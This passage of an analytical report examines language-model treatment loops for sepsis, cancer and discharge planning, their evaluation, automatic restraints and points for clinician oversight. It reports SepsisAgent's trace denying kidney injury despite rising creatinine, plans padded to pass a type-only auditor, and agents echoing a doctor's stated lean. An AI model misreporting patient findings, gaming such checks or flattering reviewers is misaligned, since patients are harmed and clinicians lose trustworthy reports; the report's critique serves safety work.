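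The gap between SepsisAgent and the other models is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. When o3 had both the simulator and the guideline text, it recommended overdoses in 0.24 percent of decisions. At 11.6 decisions an episode, that could affect at most about 3 percent of episodes, but the reported figure is 7.1 percent. So the analysis probably used o3 without the guideline text, and o3 with that text would have been a fairer comparison and come closer to the trained agent.

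The experts also had the narrow task of confirming failures that a rule had already picked out, and that rule covers only vasopressors. Wu and colleagues mention excessive fluid as a long-term risk that general models overlook, but they don't measure it. The guideline rules set a minimum for fluid but no maximum.

### One simulated stay

The paper's sample trace shows what this omission can hide. Wu and colleagues present the trace as an example of the agent using simulations to test its hypotheses. The interpretation that follows is this report's own.

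The account of SepsisAgent above began with the first decision about this patient, a 76-year-old man. At admission the agent noted that his blood pressure was above the target, his urine output was "robust" and his risk of dying was low. It still chose the very high dose of fluid, for which the simulator predicted a lactate of 1.3 mmol/L, compared with 2.3 for the low dose and 2.8 for the medium dose.

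According to these predictions, some extra fluid makes lactate worse and a lot of extra fluid makes it much better. That is possible, but chance is a simpler explanation. After the prescription, the simulated lactate was half a point above the forecast for that same dose, which is as large as the whole difference between the low and medium doses. The wide swings in the predicted platelet counts also suggest chance. Wu and colleagues say that the agent receives the simulator's average prediction, but averages should not vary this much, or change when the same dose is simulated again. If the agent was reading random draws instead, it gave an old man with breathing trouble the largest dose of fluid partly because one draw happened to be favourable.

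Four hours later, one liver enzyme had its impossible negative value and another had risen from 19 to 67 units per litre. The agent described this as "mild increases in liver enzymes". It also said it wanted to avoid fluid overload, and then simulated a smaller dose.

The published trace then skips to hour 48. The man's mean pressure was 86.5 and his lactate 1.2, both better than the targets. The agent reported that very high fluid, medium fluid, and medium fluid with a little vasopressor would all keep him stable. It chose to continue very high fluid, "especially in the early phase of sepsis management", repeating word for word the reason it had given at admission two days before.

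By then his creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, had risen from 0.9 mg/dL at hour 4 to 1.6. Over the same period his urine output had dropped from 701 to 185 mL per four hours. A creatinine rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury. The agent quoted the 1.6 reading but wrote in the same sentence that there was no evidence of kidney injury.

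The paper leaves out some steps, so the total amount of fluid the patient received is unknown. In the AI Clinician's version of the scale, the top level began at 530 mL per four hours. If SepsisAgent's top level is similar and the agent chose it at all 13 decisions, he received at least about 6.9 litres. At hour 52, the simulator indicated that he was well enough to leave intensive care.

None of the decisions shown would count as unsafe under the paper's measures. The agent gave fluid early, as the guideline requires, and it never gave a vasopressor, so it could not overdose the patient by the paper's definition. One trace can't show how often this happens. Wu and colleagues also publish a case in which they credit the agent with avoiding fluid overload in a patient who had been receiving very high doses of fluid for most of a day. Counting the fluid given in all 725 episodes would show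 which case is typical.

### Changing one fact in the chart

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared, while another kind of test checks whether a model's advice changes when a fact about the patient changes. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) asked six language models to recommend treatments for 224 cancer cases that specialists had already discussed. Turk then altered one fact in each chart and asked again. For example, if a breast tumour's HER2 status changes from positive to negative, a model should drop the drugs that target HER2.

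The *Causal Sensitivity Score* gives 1 for the right change, 0.5 for acknowledging the new fact without acting on it properly, and 0 for no change. Turk fixed the expected changes before running any model, and another language model did the scoring. These are the average scores, as percentages, for the lowest and highest of the six models:

| Change to the chart | Cases | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
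| Reverse a tumour marker | 129 | 33 | 52 |
| Add an earlier treatment that failed | 269 | 58 | 87 |
| Delete all mention of tumour markers | 80 | 23 | 41 |
| Add or remove past surgery | 306 | 4 | 17 |

An ordinary test, which checks how well the recommendations match the specialists' list, would miss this. GPT-5 ranked first of the six models on that test but fourth on sensitivity, while Grok 4.20 ranked last on the test but first on sensitivity. Six models are too few to show that the two rankings generally conflict, but these results do show that a model can match experts well without responding to the patient.

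The very low scores for surgery should be read with some caution. Turk's program altered the charts by finding and replacing text, so it could delete an operation while a later note still called the patient "post-op". It could also add curative surgery to the chart of someone whose cancer had already spread. Three medical annotators checked 49 of the surgery cases, and at least one called the altered chart incoherent in 29. A model that sensibly ignored an impossible operation scored zero. Scores stayed low in the 20 coherent cases, but 20 cases spread over six models is very little evidence. Turk also wrote the scoring rules alone, and no independent clinician has vetted them.

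Turk repeated 100 of the surgery cases with models that had to look up parts of the chart, as an agent would. Five of the six models did better, by between 2.5 and 20 percentage points, though the best scored only 27 percent. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5 percent even though it opened the same parts of the chart as the others, so missing information doesn't seem to explain its failure.

The same method could test a propose-and-revise loop directly. According to Turk, a tester can alter what a tool returns as well as the chart. With SepsisAgent, that would mean changing one number in the simulator's output, such as the platelet count or oxygen saturation, and checking whether the prescription changes. This would show whether the agent uses anything in that output besides blood pressure and lactate, without requiring an estimate of what would have happened to the patient.

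## Restraints built into the loop

Past records can't show how patients would fare under treatments that doctors rarely gave them. Some developers therefore limit how far the loop can move a treatment from what doctors did, and others check its output against fixed rules. These restraints run automatically, before any clinician sees a recommendation.

### LEON's two limits

LEON, Yao and colleagues' system, limits its language model's proposals in two ways. It penalises treatments unlike those in past records, and it restricts how scattered the proposals may be.

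Write $x$ for a treatment, $z$ for the patient and $\hat f(x;z)$ for the risk model's prediction, with higher values meaning a better outcome. The language model doesn't give the same answer every time, so its proposals form a distribution $q$. LEON tries to solve

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\hat f(x;z)]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[c(x')] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[c(x)] \le W_0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(q)\le H_0.$$

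It looks for the proposals with the best average prediction, as long as they are not too different from the past treatments $D$ or too scattered.

The function $c$ is a separate neural network, the *source critic*, trained to give high values to treatments from the records and low values to the language model's proposals. If the average values for the two groups are far apart, the network can easily distinguish the proposals from real treatments. Yao and colleagues set the limit $W_0$ to 1 for every task.

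$H$ is the *entropy* of the proposals. LEON sorts them into groups of similar treatments and computes $H=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$, where $q_i$ is the share of proposals in group $i$. If 32 proposals all fall into one group, the entropy is 0, and if they spread evenly over four groups, it is $\log 4$, about 1.39. This measure assumes that a language model is more certain about a kind of treatment when it proposes it repeatedly.

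Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so LEON gives each candidate the score

$$\mu\,[\hat f(x;z)+\lambda\, c(x)].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much familiarity counts. After each round of 32 proposals, LEON raises $\lambda$ if the proposals exceed the limit $W_0$ and lowers it if they don't. The factor $\mu$ is high when the language model proposes the best-scoring groups most often, and near zero when its proposals are unrelated to the scores. The language model reads the scores, writes a short reflection on them and proposes again, for 64 rounds. Before the first round, it also consults textbooks, medical databases and a medical language model, and writes a summary that stays in the prompt throughout.

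The argument for the first limit is a theorem. The risk model's average error on the proposed treatments is at most

$$\varepsilon + (K+\hat K)\,W_1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is its average error on the training records and $W_1$ is the distance between past and proposed treatments, which the source critic estimates. $K$ and $\hat K$ measure how sharply the true outcome and the prediction can change between similar treatments. Nobody can calculate these constants in practice, so the theorem gives a reason to keep the distance small but no figure for the error.

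The theorem also leaves out the patient, as does the source critic, which takes only treatments as input. Yao and colleagues count this as a privacy advantage because the critic needs no information about past patients. But if doctors often gave a chemotherapy combination to 50-year-olds, the critic will rate it as similar to past treatments even when LEON proposes it for a frail 85-year-old. The critic checks only whether a treatment resembles one that somebody received, not whether the data include similar patients who received it.

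### What LEON's limits achieved

Yao and colleagues tested LEON on five tasks. In each, they trained the risk model on one group of patients and chose treatments for another.

| Task | What the system chooses | Risk model trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Weekly dose of a blood thinner | White patients | Other patients |
| HIV | Any combination of 16 drugs | Patients from 2002–2008 | Patients from 2009–2020 |
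| Breast cancer | Surgery, radiotherapy and any of 27 drugs | Under 65 | 65 and over |
| Lung cancer | The same | Patients who did well | Patients who did badly |
| Adverse reaction | Probability of each grade of severity | Patients on one drug | Patients on a similar drug |

The fifth task, on lung cancer, is a prediction rather than a treatment choice. It divides patients by how long they went before their next treatment or death, which no doctor could know in advance.

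The evaluation compared LEON with ten other methods. Five were ordinary optimisation programs, such as a genetic algorithm, and three used language models. The other two were simple baselines. One used the typical treatment in the records (the average for doses and probabilities, the most common choice for drugs and procedures), and the other used the treatment the patient had actually received. Each program could query the risk model 2,048 times per patient before proposing one treatment. Across 100 patients per task, LEON came first or tied for first in four tasks and second in the fifth, for an average rank of 1.2. In the fifth task, predicting the average probabilities from the training records for every patient gave a much lower error than LEON (1.4 against 12.4).

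Nobody knows how these patients would have fared on the treatments LEON chose. For warfarin, Yao and colleagues took the "true" best dose from a published dosing formula, and for adverse reactions they used the recorded grade. For HIV and the two cancers, they trained another model on patients from the test group and treated its predictions as the truth. LEON had no access to that model, but the model was trained on the same kind of records as the risk model, with the same confounding by indication, and any error the two models share counts as a success for LEON.

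Much of the apparent gain in the breast cancer results probably comes from errors in the scoring model. According to that model, patients would have gone 72 months before their next treatment or death on LEON's choices, compared with 30 months on the treatments they received. The genetic algorithm, which has no medical knowledge and no restraints, reached 70 months. Such a program is unlikely to have found a way to more than double the time patients had on their actual treatments.

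The paper's results also make it possible to roughly separate the effect of the restraints from that of the medical knowledge. LEON with both restraints switched off gives exactly the same results as Eureka, a competing language-model system, and Yao and colleagues also ran Eureka with LEON's medical knowledge added. Lower is better in the first two columns and the last, and higher is better in the cancer columns.

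| | Warfarin error (mg/week) | HIV viral load | Breast cancer (months) | Lung cancer (months) | Adverse reaction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.54 | 4.58 | 63.5 | 25.1 | 21.3 |
| Restraints only | 2.16 | 4.57 | 55.9 | 24.6 | 13.4 |
| Knowledge only | 1.81 | 4.48 | 71.7 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| Both (LEON) | 1.36 | 4.50 | 72.4 | 32.7 | 12.4 |

When both systems had the medical knowledge, the restraints improved the warfarin doses, made almost no difference for HIV and breast cancer, and made the lung cancer result six months worse. Without the knowledge, they made the warfarin and breast cancer results worse. Most of LEON's lead in the two cancers therefore seems to come from the medical knowledge given to the language model. Yao and colleagues instead take one test as evidence that the restraints work only in combination, because either restraint alone ranked worse than neither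 (3.0 and 3.2 against 2.6), while both together ranked 1.2. But the system with neither restraint in that test, shown in the top row of this table, also lacked the medical knowledge, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the restraints.

The distance limit is also hard to set. On the lung cancer task, Yao and colleagues tried values of $W_0$ from 0 to 100, and 3 worked best. Both extremes did badly, because a very tight limit prevents LEON from exploring and a very loose one lets it rely on bad predictions. A hospital could not find the best value this way, because it would need to know how patients would have fared on treatments they never received.

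A simpler weakness of the entropy limit is that a language model can be consistent and wrong. In one warfarin case, the model's summary of medical knowledge gave the dose needed by people with the patient's gene variant as about 25 percent lower than another group's, when it is higher. The model's final dose was off by 2.3 mg a week, compared with an average error of 1.4 mg. An operator can also make a language model look certain by turning down the setting that controls its randomness, which makes its proposals agree whether or not any knowledge supports them. The scoring may also be faulty. The warfarin scores printed in the paper are negative, and multiplying a negative score by a larger $\mu$ lowers it, so a more consistent round would be penalized.

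### R-LLMC: the best of eight

R-LLMC, the sepsis system that Pei and colleagues built, uses separate models to propose and rank treatments. A language model learns from the records which of 25 dose combinations doctors would choose, with no information about outcomes, and assigns each combination an exact probability. The system draws eight candidates from this distribution, with repeats allowed, which yields 4.6 different treatments on average. A critic trained on survival then ranks them, and the system selects the top-ranked one. Another language model writes the explanation after the dose is chosen, so the explanation cannot affect the dose.

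The critic is designed to give pessimistic estimates. It combines three small neural networks, each with two outputs, called *heads*, that estimate the value of the same treatment from different random starting points. The system averages each head over the three networks and uses the lower average. In the earlier example of eight equally good treatments, the winner looked 2.8 points better than it was. Taking the lower of two heads' estimates would reduce that to about 1.2 points if their errors were independent. These heads learn from the same records, so they share some errors and the real reduction is probably smaller.

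The system also passes over candidates for which the critic's heads give widely different values. This gap tends to be wider for treatments with little data. Pei and colleagues set the cutoff for the gap at a level that would pass over a quarter of the doctors' own recorded choices. The system prefers any candidate below the cutoff to any candidate above it, whatever their estimated values. If all eight are above it, the system ignores the cutoff and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The filter therefore has no effect when the estimates for every candidate are uncertain, which is when it would be most useful.

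All of this reduces to one formula. Rank the 25 treatments from worst to best, with those above the cutoff at the bottom. Let $F(a)$ be the probability that a single draw ranks no higher than treatment $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability that it ranks strictly lower. Treatment $a$ wins if all $N$ draws rank no higher than $a$ and at least one of them is $a$ itself, so

$$\pi_N(a)=F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N.$$

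Suppose doctors would choose the critic's highest-scoring treatment 5 percent of the time. Then $F=1$ and $F^-=0.95$, and with 8 candidates the system chooses it with probability $1-0.95^8$, or 34 percent. With 32 candidates, the probability is 81 percent. The system never chooses a treatment to which the language model gives zero probability, however many candidates it draws, and it can't make any treatment more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the language model.

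There is also a limit on the overall change. If $p(a)$ is the language model's probability for treatment $a$, then

$$\sum_a \pi_N(a)\log\frac{\pi_N(a)}{p(a)}\ \le\ \log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The left side is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, expressed in nats when the logarithm is natural. For $N=8$ the limit is $2.08-0.875$, or about 1.2 nats, so the treatments the system selects have become at most about 3.3 times as likely on average. For $N=32$ the limit is about 2.5 nats. The limit holds even if the critic is completely wrong.

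### What 1.2 nats permits

This limit restricts how much more likely a treatment can become, but hardly restricts how much less likely. Suppose doctors give the standard treatment 40 percent of the time and the critic ranks it last. The system then chooses it only if all eight draws produce it, which has a probability of $0.4^8$, or about 0.07 percent. The limit allows this drop.

It also applies to each decision separately. If the critic's top-ranked option at each of three consecutive decisions is one that doctors choose 5 percent of the time, doctors would give that sequence to about one patient in 8,000, whereas R-LLMC would give it to one in 26. Stays in the test data averaged between nine and ten decisions.

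The limit measures distance from the language model's imitation of doctors' choices, not from their actual choices. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not ensure the data include enough records of the treatment the system selects.

Restraints of this kind protect against treatments that the records barely cover, but their most serious gap is that they do nothing about a common treatment that the records misrepresent. In the earlier example of confounding, doctors treated half of 1,000 patients, and treatment looked harmful because the records omitted severity. An imitation model trained on those records would propose treatment half the time. The critic would score no treatment higher, so the best of eight proposals would be no treatment in 99.6 percent of cases, and almost as many patients would die as under the unrestrained loop. The critic's heads would probably agree, because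 both options have plenty of data, and LEON's source critic would also rate both as familiar.

### What R-LLMC gained

On 500 held-out patients from MIMIC-III, Pei and colleagues estimated a value of 0.881 for R-LLMC and 0.667 for the doctors, a gain of 0.214 (95 percent interval 0.091 to 0.300). The scale counts survival as +1 and death as −1, slightly discounted for longer stays. With stays of average length, a policy that saved every patient would score about 0.92. R-LLMC's score would therefore correspond to a death rate of about 2 percent, compared with the actual rate of 15 percent.

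A drop that large is not believable. The paper reports an effective sample size of 1.9 patients out of 500, with a single patient carrying two thirds of the weight, so the estimate is weak. Pei and colleagues rely on its agreement with a second estimate, fitted Q evaluation, which gave R-LLMC 0.685 and the doctors 0.567. But the first estimate uses the same fitted models, so the two are not independent.

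Tests with parts of the system removed help to show what each restraint did:

| | Main estimate | Fitted Q evaluation | Decisions far from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.108 | 0.583 | not reported |
| Best of eight, no disagreement filter | 1.022 | 0.678 | not reported |
| Best of eight with filter (R-LLMC) | 0.881 | 0.685 | 47% |
| Critic's favourite among all 25 | 0.931 | 0.684 | 92% |

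The last column gives the share of decisions where the rule's probability of choosing the treatment the doctor actually gave was more than 20 times, or less than one-twentieth of, the estimated probability that doctors would choose it.

Without the filter, the main estimate is 1.022, above the scale's maximum of 1. The filter brought it back into range but hardly changed the other estimate. Pei and colleagues describe the filter as a conservative option that stabilises the evaluation rather than a source of benefit, which seems right. When they replaced the language model with a small neural network that also imitated doctors, selection still raised the fitted Q estimate, so the gain does not depend on having a language model. The filter, however, lowered that estimate from 0.769 to 0.711.

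Selecting the treatment that the critic scored highest out of all 25 produced about the same estimated value as choosing from eight. The restriction to eight therefore gave up no benefit detectable in the records, and it kept the system closer to what doctors do, although nearly half of the system's decisions were still far from practice.

Pei and colleagues also tried the system on 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital, 34 percent of whom died. They left the language model unchanged and refitted the critic to local records. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so there may have been no gain. The test covered only vasopressors. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers blended each rule with the doctors' estimated practice before scoring it. After blending, a rule that chose doses at random scored 0.330, the same as the doctors, so the test provides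 little evidence about R-LLMC.

### Dose limits, plausibility checks and fallbacks

A fixed rule can use knowledge that isn't in the records, so it could catch some of the errors that remain when treatments are only required to stay close to past practice. Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026) combine several such rules in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*. Their software chooses treatments by reinforcement learning in a patient simulator and uses a language model only to explain the result. The same rules could be applied to a loop in which a language model proposes and revises treatments.

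One check still depends on past practice. A model $b(a\mid s)$ estimates how likely doctors would be to choose treatment $a$ for a patient in state $s$, and the software may consider only

$$\{a : b(a\mid s) > \tau\}.$$

Unlike LEON's source critic, this condition takes the patient into account. It is also a strict cutoff. If $\tau$ were 5 percent, the software could never give a treatment that doctors chose for 4.9 percent of similar patients, but could give all of them one that doctors chose for 5.1 percent. The paper's formula for live use omits this condition and selects the best of all treatments, though that may be only a notation error.

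Another restraint acts on the simulator. Each variable runs from 0 to 1, and the next state is

$$s_{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(s_t+0.05\tanh(f),\,0,\,1\big),$$

where $f$ is the neural network's output. Because $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, no variable can move by more than 5 percent of its range in one step, and "clip" stops it from leaving the range. A rule like this would have prevented the negative enzyme value in SepsisAgent's trace. But it also prevents the simulator from predicting a sudden collapse, because a fall in blood pressure across half its range would take at least ten steps. If the software codes tumour status as 0 or 1, a simulated patient needs at least 20 steps to become tumour-free, and the real patients in the study averaged about four treatments each. Predictions that always look plausible can leave out the events that a safety check most needs to detect.

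The remaining checks apply to the patient's readings and the recommendation. In a dataset of 10,000 simulated courses of treatment, the software checked whether blood pressure, heart rate, glucose, oxygen and temperature were within set ranges, and whether a drug was contraindicated. An oxygen level below 0.80 triggered a "conservative fallback" and a request for an expert. The paper doesn't specify what treatment the fallback gives, which matters because doing less is not always safer for a patient short of oxygen. The software also refers cases to an expert when its five value networks disagree strongly, though in these experiments a trained model took the place of the expert.

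Qin and colleagues report that their method and the four methods they compared it with all complied with the rules 100 percent of the time. On real records of 587 patients with ovarian cancer, the estimated benefit of these five methods ranged from 1.6 to 33.3, so compliance is evidently a poor measure of treatment quality. The rules for the cancer patients required a valid stage and tumour status, an age between 18 and 90, and reasonable general fitness. They test whether the record makes sense and whether the patient is eligible, but none checks the recommended drugs against the patient's condition.

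Full compliance in the simulated data is also hard to interpret. The simulator draws glucose from a bell curve that puts about a third of patients outside the permitted range, so the safety module presumably had to intervene often. The paper does not report how often it did or what happened to those patients afterwards, which would show whether the rules helped.

Qin and colleagues also list limits on medication doses among their safeguards, but their experiments could not test these limits because neither dataset contains doses, only types of treatment. A hard dose limit is the simplest restraint. The software rejects or reduces any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the risk model predicts. But a series of permitted doses can add up to a dangerous total. The 76-year-old in SepsisAgent's trace may have received nearly seven litres of fluid in doses that were each within ordinary practice.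 Only a limit on the running total, or a rule requiring a kidney check before each dose, would have stopped that.

### Checking a written plan

Rules can also check a plan written in words. In *Planner–Auditor Twin* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote discharge plans for 50 past patients from the MIMIC-IV database. Each plan listed actions with deadlines, and the model rated its confidence in the plan. A short program, the auditor, then checked whether the plan included all four required types of action: follow-up appointments, medication review, patient education and symptom monitoring.

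On the first attempt, 32 percent of plans included all four. When the system could revise its drafts, 86 percent did, and each plan took about two seconds longer. The share of plans that failed the audit despite a confidence of 0.8 or more fell from 66 to 14 percent. When the researchers then reran seven such failures, all seven passed.

The rule is easy to satisfy because the auditor checks only the type of each action. A plan that lists the wrong drug under medication passes, and so does one whose patient education consists of a single useless sentence. Revising a plan until the auditor finds nothing missing is a search against a score, and a language model can meet this score by adding a line. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the plans or check their medical content. The auditor also only records a pass or a fail, and the plan goes ahead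 either way.

The researchers report that revision also made the model's confidence more reliable, but this seems to be only because its results improved. Average confidence barely changed, from 0.88 before revision to 0.86 after it. The researchers suggest sending failed plans with low confidence to a person and rerunning those with high confidence. In this experiment, all 33 plans that failed the audit on the first attempt had high confidence, so none would have gone to a person.

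### The case against staying close to past practice

The main objection to LEON's distance limit and R-LLMC's imitation is that past practice contains mistakes. Pei and colleagues accept that imitating doctors ignores outcomes and so reproduces practice instead of improving it. If doctors tend to give too much fluid, an imitation model will propose too much fluid. A mock-up of R-LLMC's interface shows what this could look like. The system recommends continuing a high volume of fluid for a patient who has already had a lot of fluid and whose blood pressure is stable and lactate is normal. An imaginary reviewer cuts the dose from the highest level to the lowest.

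The restraints can also block better treatments. If doctors would choose a treatment for one patient in 1,000, R-LLMC with eight candidates would choose it for at most eight in 1,000, even if the critic correctly ranked it first. In LEON's lung cancer results, removing the restraints improved the outcome by six months according to the scoring model. If that model can be trusted, this may be the same effect.

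One reply is that doctors differ from one another, so staying within their practice still leaves room to improve. R-LLMC's imitation model spreads its probability about as widely as if seven treatments were equally likely. If half of doctors already make the better choice and the critic recognises it, choosing the best of eight sampled treatments raises its use from 50 to 99.6 percent. But this doesn't help where doctors all make the same mistake.

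A stronger reply is that the records could not confirm that a treatment outside past practice was better. When Pei and colleagues removed the restraint, the estimated benefit hardly changed. Examples of model exploitation in this field suggest that an unfamiliar treatment with an excellent predicted outcome is more likely to be an error than a discovery, and a trial is the way to find out. A loop that can't propose such treatments loses little as long as somebody is running the trials.

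The reply fails once a trial has succeeded, because the restraint stays in force after the records go out of date. The 16 drugs in LEON's HIV task were the most common in its database. They include zalcitabine, which its manufacturer stopped selling in 2006, but no integrase inhibitors, the class that treatment guidelines now recommend first. LEON's language model could draw on a textbook that describes integrase inhibitors, but it could not propose one, because they are not among the task's options. Even if it could, the source critic would penalise the drug for being absent from the records. Someone would have to add the new treatment to the list of options and to the reference data, and give the risk model some evidence about its effects. Neither paper describes how to do this.

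## Where a clinician can stop or redirect the loop

Automatic restraints let through some errors that a person could catch. A dose can be common in the records and within every limit but still wrong for a patient who has declined intensive treatment. A clinician could step in before the search starts, while it runs, when it produces an order, or after the treatment.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law for comment on 24 November that sets a demanding standard for such reviews (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample of outputs, checking an output after it has reached the patient, or confirming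 only that a form is complete does not count. The draft also excludes reviews where the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, or where the reviewer has too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

Of the four points, only approval of the final order clearly meets this standard. The other three can still catch errors that a person reviewing the finished order would miss.

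### How much the loop may do alone

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* argues that existing frameworks do not define how human oversight should change as clinical AI gains autonomy. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, proposes a five-level scale. The right-hand column adds an example of what a sepsis loop might do at each level.

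| Level | Name | A sepsis loop at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the simulator's predictions for doses the doctor enters |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Searches for a dose and recommends it; the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Searches and prepares the order, which goes out only if the doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Adjusts the vasopressor within a set range without asking each time |
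| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Reassesses the patient every four hours and changes both treatments itself |

At A0 the doctor does the searching, but lucky scores are still a problem. If she tries ten doses and picks the one with the best prediction, she favours doses that the simulator overrates, just as a program would. SepsisAgent works at or near A4 in its simulation, where it carries out its own prescriptions.

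The scale has two important boundaries. The software crosses the *action-enablement boundary*, between A1 and A2, when it starts to prepare orders that are ready to carry out. A clinician must then give informed approval for each patient before an order is released. The software crosses the *delegation boundary*, between A2 and A3, when it starts to act without anyone approving the individual case at the time. A hospital could cross this second boundary by accident if its doctors approve prepared orders without time to judge them. The system would be classified as A2 but operate as A3. Under Utah's draft, it could then count as a system that treats patients "without meaningful review", which may operate only under a special agreement with the state.

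A level applies to one task and action in one workflow, so the same loop could be at A1 for fluid and A3 for vasopressors. Another viewpoint, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), suggests how a hospital might choose a level. It argues that the authority of AI that acts physically on patients should depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or compensate for it, and on whether its consequences are bounded. A loop that controlled an infusion pump would raise the same questions. The effect of a vasopressor usually fades within minutes of stopping the infusion, while several litres of excess fluid can take days to remove. By these criteria, vasopressors are the better candidate for delegation, although a wrong dose can do harm faster.

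Liu and Liu propose that each delegated task have an *automation scope of practice*, which records what the software may do and under what conditions. An *autonomy safety case* then links that permission to evidence from where the hospital uses the system and describes the remaining risks. If a condition fails, the software should withhold the action, drop to a lower level or stop. For example, a loop that adjusts vasopressors could drop from A3 to A2 when the patient's continuous pressure reading fails. The proposal is conceptual, and Liu and Liu say independent researchers still need to test whether people would assign the same systems to the same levels, how much work the scheme creates and how it affects care. They also stress that a hospital need not aim for the top of the scale.

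The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents on 13 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), its core principle is that an AI system must earn clinical authority with evidence and keep it by performing well. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. A footnote defines the framework's term "licensure" as authorisation to operate "in a defined clinical capacity", not as a licence to practise medicine.

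Nonalgorithmic describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would license an AI company as a health care provider. The company would automatically receive a provisional licence if the state did not decide within 90 days. Under the AMA's principle, by contrast, the loops described so far would warrant little authority of their own, because their evidence comes from past records and simulations.

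### Approving the goal and the options

A reviewer can examine the loop's objective, permitted treatments and limits before any search starts. This is the best time to catch a badly chosen objective. A sepsis specialist who read SepsisAgent's reward formula might have asked why it gave lactate so much weight. An HIV specialist would probably have noticed that LEON's 16 permitted drugs included no integrase inhibitors.

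The reviewer can't tell from a list of 25 doses which ones the simulator overrates. A sensible goal such as survival doesn't protect the patient if the simulator's predictions about what achieves it are wrong.

A committee might take several hours to approve the goal and the options, but one approval covers every patient, and any mistake in it affects them all. Details that differ between patients need a separate bedside check, in which a clinician might spend a minute or two entering a pressure target, a limit on total fluid and any treatment the patient has refused. If the system is trained by reinforcement learning, the committee also has to meet before training begins. Once SepsisAgent has been trained to favor low lactate, a doctor can't easily undo that training, though she can still remove doses from its list.

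Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, argue that an agent's plan should not go beyond its authorised scope without a clinician's explicit approval. A loop that finds no suitable treatment among those permitted would therefore have to stop and request approval before considering others.

### Asking for help during the search

A loop can also ask when its model is uncertain. The digital-twin system that Qin and colleagues built does this with five networks that each estimate the long-run value of every treatment. For treatment $a$, let $\mu_a$ be the average of the five estimates and $\sigma_a$ their standard deviation. The software flags the case for an expert if

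$$\tanh\left(\max_a \frac{\sigma_a}{|\mu_a|}\right) > 0.2,$$

which happens when the estimates for at least one treatment vary by more than about 20 percent of their average.

Suppose five networks estimate the value of one treatment at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and of another at 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Both standard deviations are about 0.7, which is 7 percent of the average for the better treatment and 41 percent for the worse one. The software flags the case, although all five networks rank the same treatment higher. It would flag nothing if the estimates did not show which of two good treatments was better, as long as the estimates for each treatment varied by no more than about 20 percent.

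The software flagged 13.1 percent of simulated cases and 39.9 percent of ovarian cancer cases. Qin and colleagues attribute the higher figure to genuine clinical uncertainty. The formula may also contribute, because the cancer data have 47 possible treatment combinations, compared with five in the simulation, and each combination is another chance to cross the threshold. Few of the cancer treatments had led to a good outcome, so some average values may also have been close to zero, which inflates the ratio.

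Because a trained model stood in for the expert, these rates show how often the software would request review but not whether an expert's review would help. The design also collects flagged cases until it has enough to select a varied batch for review. This is an efficient way to gather training data, but a patient with falling blood pressure can't wait for the batch to fill. A bedside version would have to pause the search and page a clinician.

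The clinician would see the patient's current state, the candidate treatments so far and their scores. She could correct a faulty reading, supply a fact missing from the chart or point out that a predicted platelet count is absurd. She would not be asked about cases in which the model was confident but wrong. SepsisAgent's test patients had about 11.6 decisions each. A query rate of 13 percent would therefore mean one or two interruptions per patient, and a rate of 40 percent would mean between four and five.

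A doctor's answer to the agent can also distort its search for a treatment. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, warns that language models tend to adopt the view of the latest authoritative input. If the doctor says she leans towards more fluid, the agent may argue confidently for more fluid, and she may mistake that for independent support. Asking her for facts, such as whether the patient has heart failure, carries less of this risk than asking for her opinion of a dose.

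### Which cases to refer

*Selective referral* means sending only some cases to a person. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which the AI acts alone on cases that meet set criteria and supports clinicians on the rest. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* describes three tiers of actions: those that run automatically, those that a clinician must confirm and those that require escalation. For example, spotting a missing blood test could be automatic. The thresholds should depend on the task and on the harm an error could do.

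In principle, the loop should refer patient $x$ when

$$h_L(x) - h_C(x) > c.$$

Here $h_L(x)$ is the expected harm if the loop's choice goes ahead unreviewed, $h_C(x)$ is the expected harm if a clinician reviews it first, and $c$ is the cost of her time on the same scale. In research on *learning to defer*, a model uses past cases to learn when a person is likely to do better, so the rule accounts for both the clinician's weaknesses and the machine's. Qin and colleagues' rule uses only the disagreement between the networks. Both approaches have the same difficulty with treatments, because estimating the harm of the loop's choice means predicting what an unused treatment would have done.

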